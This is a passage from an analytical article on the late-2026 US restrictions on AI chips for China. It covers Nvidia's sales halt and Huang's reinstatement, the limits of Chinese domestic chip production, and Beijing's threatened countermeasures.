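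The timing of the halt does not establish that the scandal or the November rule caused it. Kress announced it five days after Huang resigned and one day after the rule came out, but the rule dealt with data centres outside China and did not withdraw the H200 licences. Nvidia's new chairman, Harvey Jones, encouraged the link by saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle.

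Beijing's import limits offer a more ordinary explanation. With about 600,000 H200s already stuck in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. Its sales figure of $2.4 billion comes to only $4,000 for each of those chips, about a third of the price of a workstation card, which suggests that customers had not paid for most of them. Nvidia may therefore have still owned much of the stock, and would have risked its own money by shipping more.

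The halt may also be short. In August Nvidia expected almost no revenue from Chinese data centres in the following quarter, but it then sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips. A forecast that leaves China out reflects cautious accounting, so it is a poor guide to what will happen.

### Why Huang's return changed little

On 23 November Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Huang as chief executive. Days earlier Jones had said the company would not rehire him because his behaviour was inconsistent with its code of conduct. President Trump had campaigned for his return and claimed much of the credit. Nvidia's shares rose 33%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors* (2026).

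Huang's reinstatement came at a bad time for Chinese customers. The rule on remote access had taken effect four days earlier, and neither he nor Nvidia's board could change it. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on the day he returned, and three days later news broke that Nvidia had halted server shipments to South-east Asia. The company was therefore restricting its customers more tightly with Huang back in charge than it had before he left.

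Agencies including the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, were also still investigating Nvidia over matters ranging from possible accounting irregularities to chip smuggling. Lawmakers still wanted to question Huang. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) records that Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had acted unlawfully, but in the same statement told Nvidia to continue its "thorough internal investigation" of its compliance with export controls.

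On 17 November, while Huang was still out of the company, Nvidia also announced a National Security and Export Control Committee of the board to oversee export compliance and global trade risks. A separate committee was investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and the company was looking for a chief compliance officer. An executive who wanted to approve a doubtful sale in Malaysia would now have to expect questions from several people with oversight duties.

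George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia would "surely double down on compliance" to avoid another accusation of being too close to China. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thought the lesson for China was that it could not depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

Huang may still have had influence, since a president who had publicly lobbied for his job would presumably still take his calls. But using that access to help Chinese customers would do him more harm than before. Those customers had begun to protect themselves. Reuters reported on 23 November that some had cancelled orders or hesitated to place them after he resigned.

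### Whether domestic chips can fill the gap

Nvidia supplied 55% of China's AI chips in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research. If Nvidia stopped supplying the market and its size stayed the same, other suppliers would have to ship 2.2 times as many chips. IDC estimated Nvidia's share at 34% for the first half of 2026. At that share, they would need to ship about 1.5 times as many. Both estimates cover chips delivered in China and would not normally include the machines that Chinese companies rented in Johor.

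The Institute for Progress had projected that Chinese companies would rent 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Replacing them would take about 3.7 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, counting each as three-quarters of an H100. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make around 600,000 910Cs in 2026. These figures overstate the shortfall, because the rule lets some rentals continue and Huawei makes other chips, but they show why nobody expected a quick replacement.

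Huawei's newer designs do not solve this problem. According to the company's roadmap, the Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half the H100's rate. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of them, which takes more electricity and more production capacity. Cambricon aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators of all kinds in 2026, according to another Bloomberg report from 2025. Both companies' figures come from plans made a year earlier and do not show what their factories delivered.

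Manufacturing is the main obstacle. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was already running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Both claims come from Ho alone. If the 98% figure covers all of SMIC, it includes many lines for older, simpler chips and doesn't show exactly how close the advanced lines were to full capacity.

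SMIC can't easily add production lines for advanced chips. US and allied controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. It can make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, but this takes longer and creates more chances for defects. Even with years of orders, SMIC might not produce many more working chips in 2027.

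Foreign factories had also become harder to use. Reuters reported that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the November rule closed a route that had let certain companies use TSMC's factories without individual licences. TSMC was generally steering them towards its 28-nanometre and 40-nanometre processes. These suit many car and household electronics, but the 28-nanometre generation dates from 2011, and a chip made on it would be far too slow and power-hungry to compete with an H100. Chinese designers also faced tighter limits on using Samsung's factories.

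The rule increased demand for domestic chips while reducing the number of factories that could make them. Chip designers with secure manufacturing capacity at SMIC were in the best position. Smaller companies that had relied on TSMC could be left without a manufacturer, even if they had a good product and willing buyers.

### Laboratories that rent from their rivals

Ho expected Chinese AI companies to compete for scarce computing power inside China. He thought Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba would do best because they had invested early in their own data centres and hardware. Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which develop models but lack infrastructure on that scale, would be the most vulnerable. If they could no longer rent computing power abroad, they would have to rent it from their competitors.

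When capacity is short, Alibaba can use its chips to train Qwen first and rent out what remains, or raise the price. Its rival Moonshot may end up waiting even if Alibaba isn't trying to harm it. Large companies can also pay for the transition with profits from shopping, games or advertising. Alibaba earned 64.5 billion yuan in the quarter to the end of September.

The White House had accused Moonshot of training models in Thailand. In late November, Reuters reported the company's warning that losing overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Z.ai had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model.

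The start-ups still have some hope, because the big companies also earn money from them. Tencent had recently begun giving more of its computing power to outside customers, and its revenue from renting out GPUs rose more than 30% from the second quarter to the third, according to 卫夕指北. Lau also said that WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI assistant for office work, had become the biggest customer of almost every Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights. Tencent would harm WorkBuddy if it denied chips to all of those laboratories, but it could still keep the best chips for Hunyuan.

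### Slower models or faster self-reliance

People who expect the curbs to hold back Chinese AI and people who expect them to strengthen Chinese chipmakers could both be right, because they are often talking about different years.

| Claim | Made by | When it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The next Hunyuan takes longer | Lau, Tencent | Within months |
| Releases of new models slow significantly | Ho, Maybank | Within months |
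| Moonshot's major releases come more than a year apart | Moonshot | During 2027 |
| Alibaba's own chips support very large training runs | Wu, Alibaba | By the end of March 2027 |
| T-Head supplies most of Alibaba's new AI chips | Wu, Alibaba | After 2027 |
| Chinese chipmakers take Nvidia's market and use the revenue to catch up | Huang and others | Over several years |

The best evidence for a slowdown is that Tencent warned investors about one. Companies seldom volunteer that their main model will be late, although the new American rule is also a convenient excuse for a delay that was coming anyway. Z.ai's missed schedule is harder to interpret because Reuters reported it within about a week of the rule taking effect. A large model takes months to build, so some of the delay may have had other causes. Moonshot's figure is a forecast, and the company has an interest in showing how much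 damage the rule could do.

The other side argues, as Huang often has, that tighter controls reduce American revenue and strengthen Chinese rivals. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia profits if Washington accepts this argument, but the budget changes of early December are good evidence for the claim about lost revenue, because three of Nvidia's biggest Chinese customers reacted to tighter controls by planning to buy from Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame and their own chip units.

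Alibaba's statements support the second half of the argument. Wu said domestic computing power was developing "faster than we expected" and that cloud and AI profit margins should improve considerably by 2028, as Alibaba relied less on chips from outside suppliers. If that happens, a company that turned to its own chips under pressure may keep using them even if Nvidia is allowed back. But Wu had reasons to sound optimistic, because an Alibaba subsidiary sells the product he was describing and investors had just heard about a smaller building programme.

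Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Ng that tighter controls would strengthen the Chinese camp that wanted to concentrate on domestic chips. But he also said China was committed to developing its own semiconductors whatever Washington did with its controls. That weakens Huang's case, because if China would have built up Huawei anyway, selling it more Nvidia chips would only have helped Chinese laboratories in the meantime. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the licensed H200s also suggests that its commitment to domestic chips didn't depend on US controls.

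The argument therefore depends on whether extra money can produce extra chips. When a factory has spare capacity, new orders raise output fairly quickly. SMIC apparently had almost none, so in 2027 much of the money may only raise prices and lengthen queues. Over a longer period, the resulting profits can pay for new factories, Chinese-made equipment and better software. Customers forced to adapt their programs to Huawei's chips will also not need to repeat all that work.

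Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, held roughly this view before the rule appeared. Zhu told Ng that greater determination would not immediately close the gap with Nvidia, TSMC or the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix. Pressure on China would certainly rise in the short term, Zhu said, and what followed would depend on further breakthroughs. Lau was more optimistic about the longer term, expecting the US restrictions to slow AI but the domestic supply chain to catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

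A year's delay could still do lasting harm. If the best American models improve quickly and help their makers build the next generation, a Chinese laboratory that misses one generation may be further behind when its domestic chips arrive. It could also lose ground in customers and revenue. But Tencent reported large recent gains in how much text a fixed number of chips could generate, and its Hy4 Flash model cost 95% less to use than the full Hy4. Such improvements let a company serve more users with the chips it has, though they help less with training a much larger model.

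### Beijing's reply

The day after Washington announced the rule, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law beyond America's borders, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said the rule went against understandings between the two countries and that China would take "necessary steps" to protect its interests.

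The Commerce Ministry was more specific about the conditions. It expressed strong dissatisfaction, accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and asked it to return to consultation. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way. Neither ministry named a measure or set a deadline. Trump was on his way to Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping, which gave both governments a reason to leave room for a deal.

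The threat was credible because Beijing had carried out similar threats that year. In August it responded to measures by the US Federal Communications Commission and Department of Homeland Security. It tightened controls on exports of drone parts and technology to the United States, put six American entities on a countermeasures list, and opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers. The Commerce Ministry called that response "generally restrained" and promised more if new restrictions followed, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

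Beijing could also ease the shortage without retaliating, by letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The best estimates put the 600,000 chips at about 60% of the capacity that Chinese companies rented abroad. They would be a one-off supply, subject to American licence conditions, and Chinese chipmakers would lose some of the orders they had just gained from the November rule.
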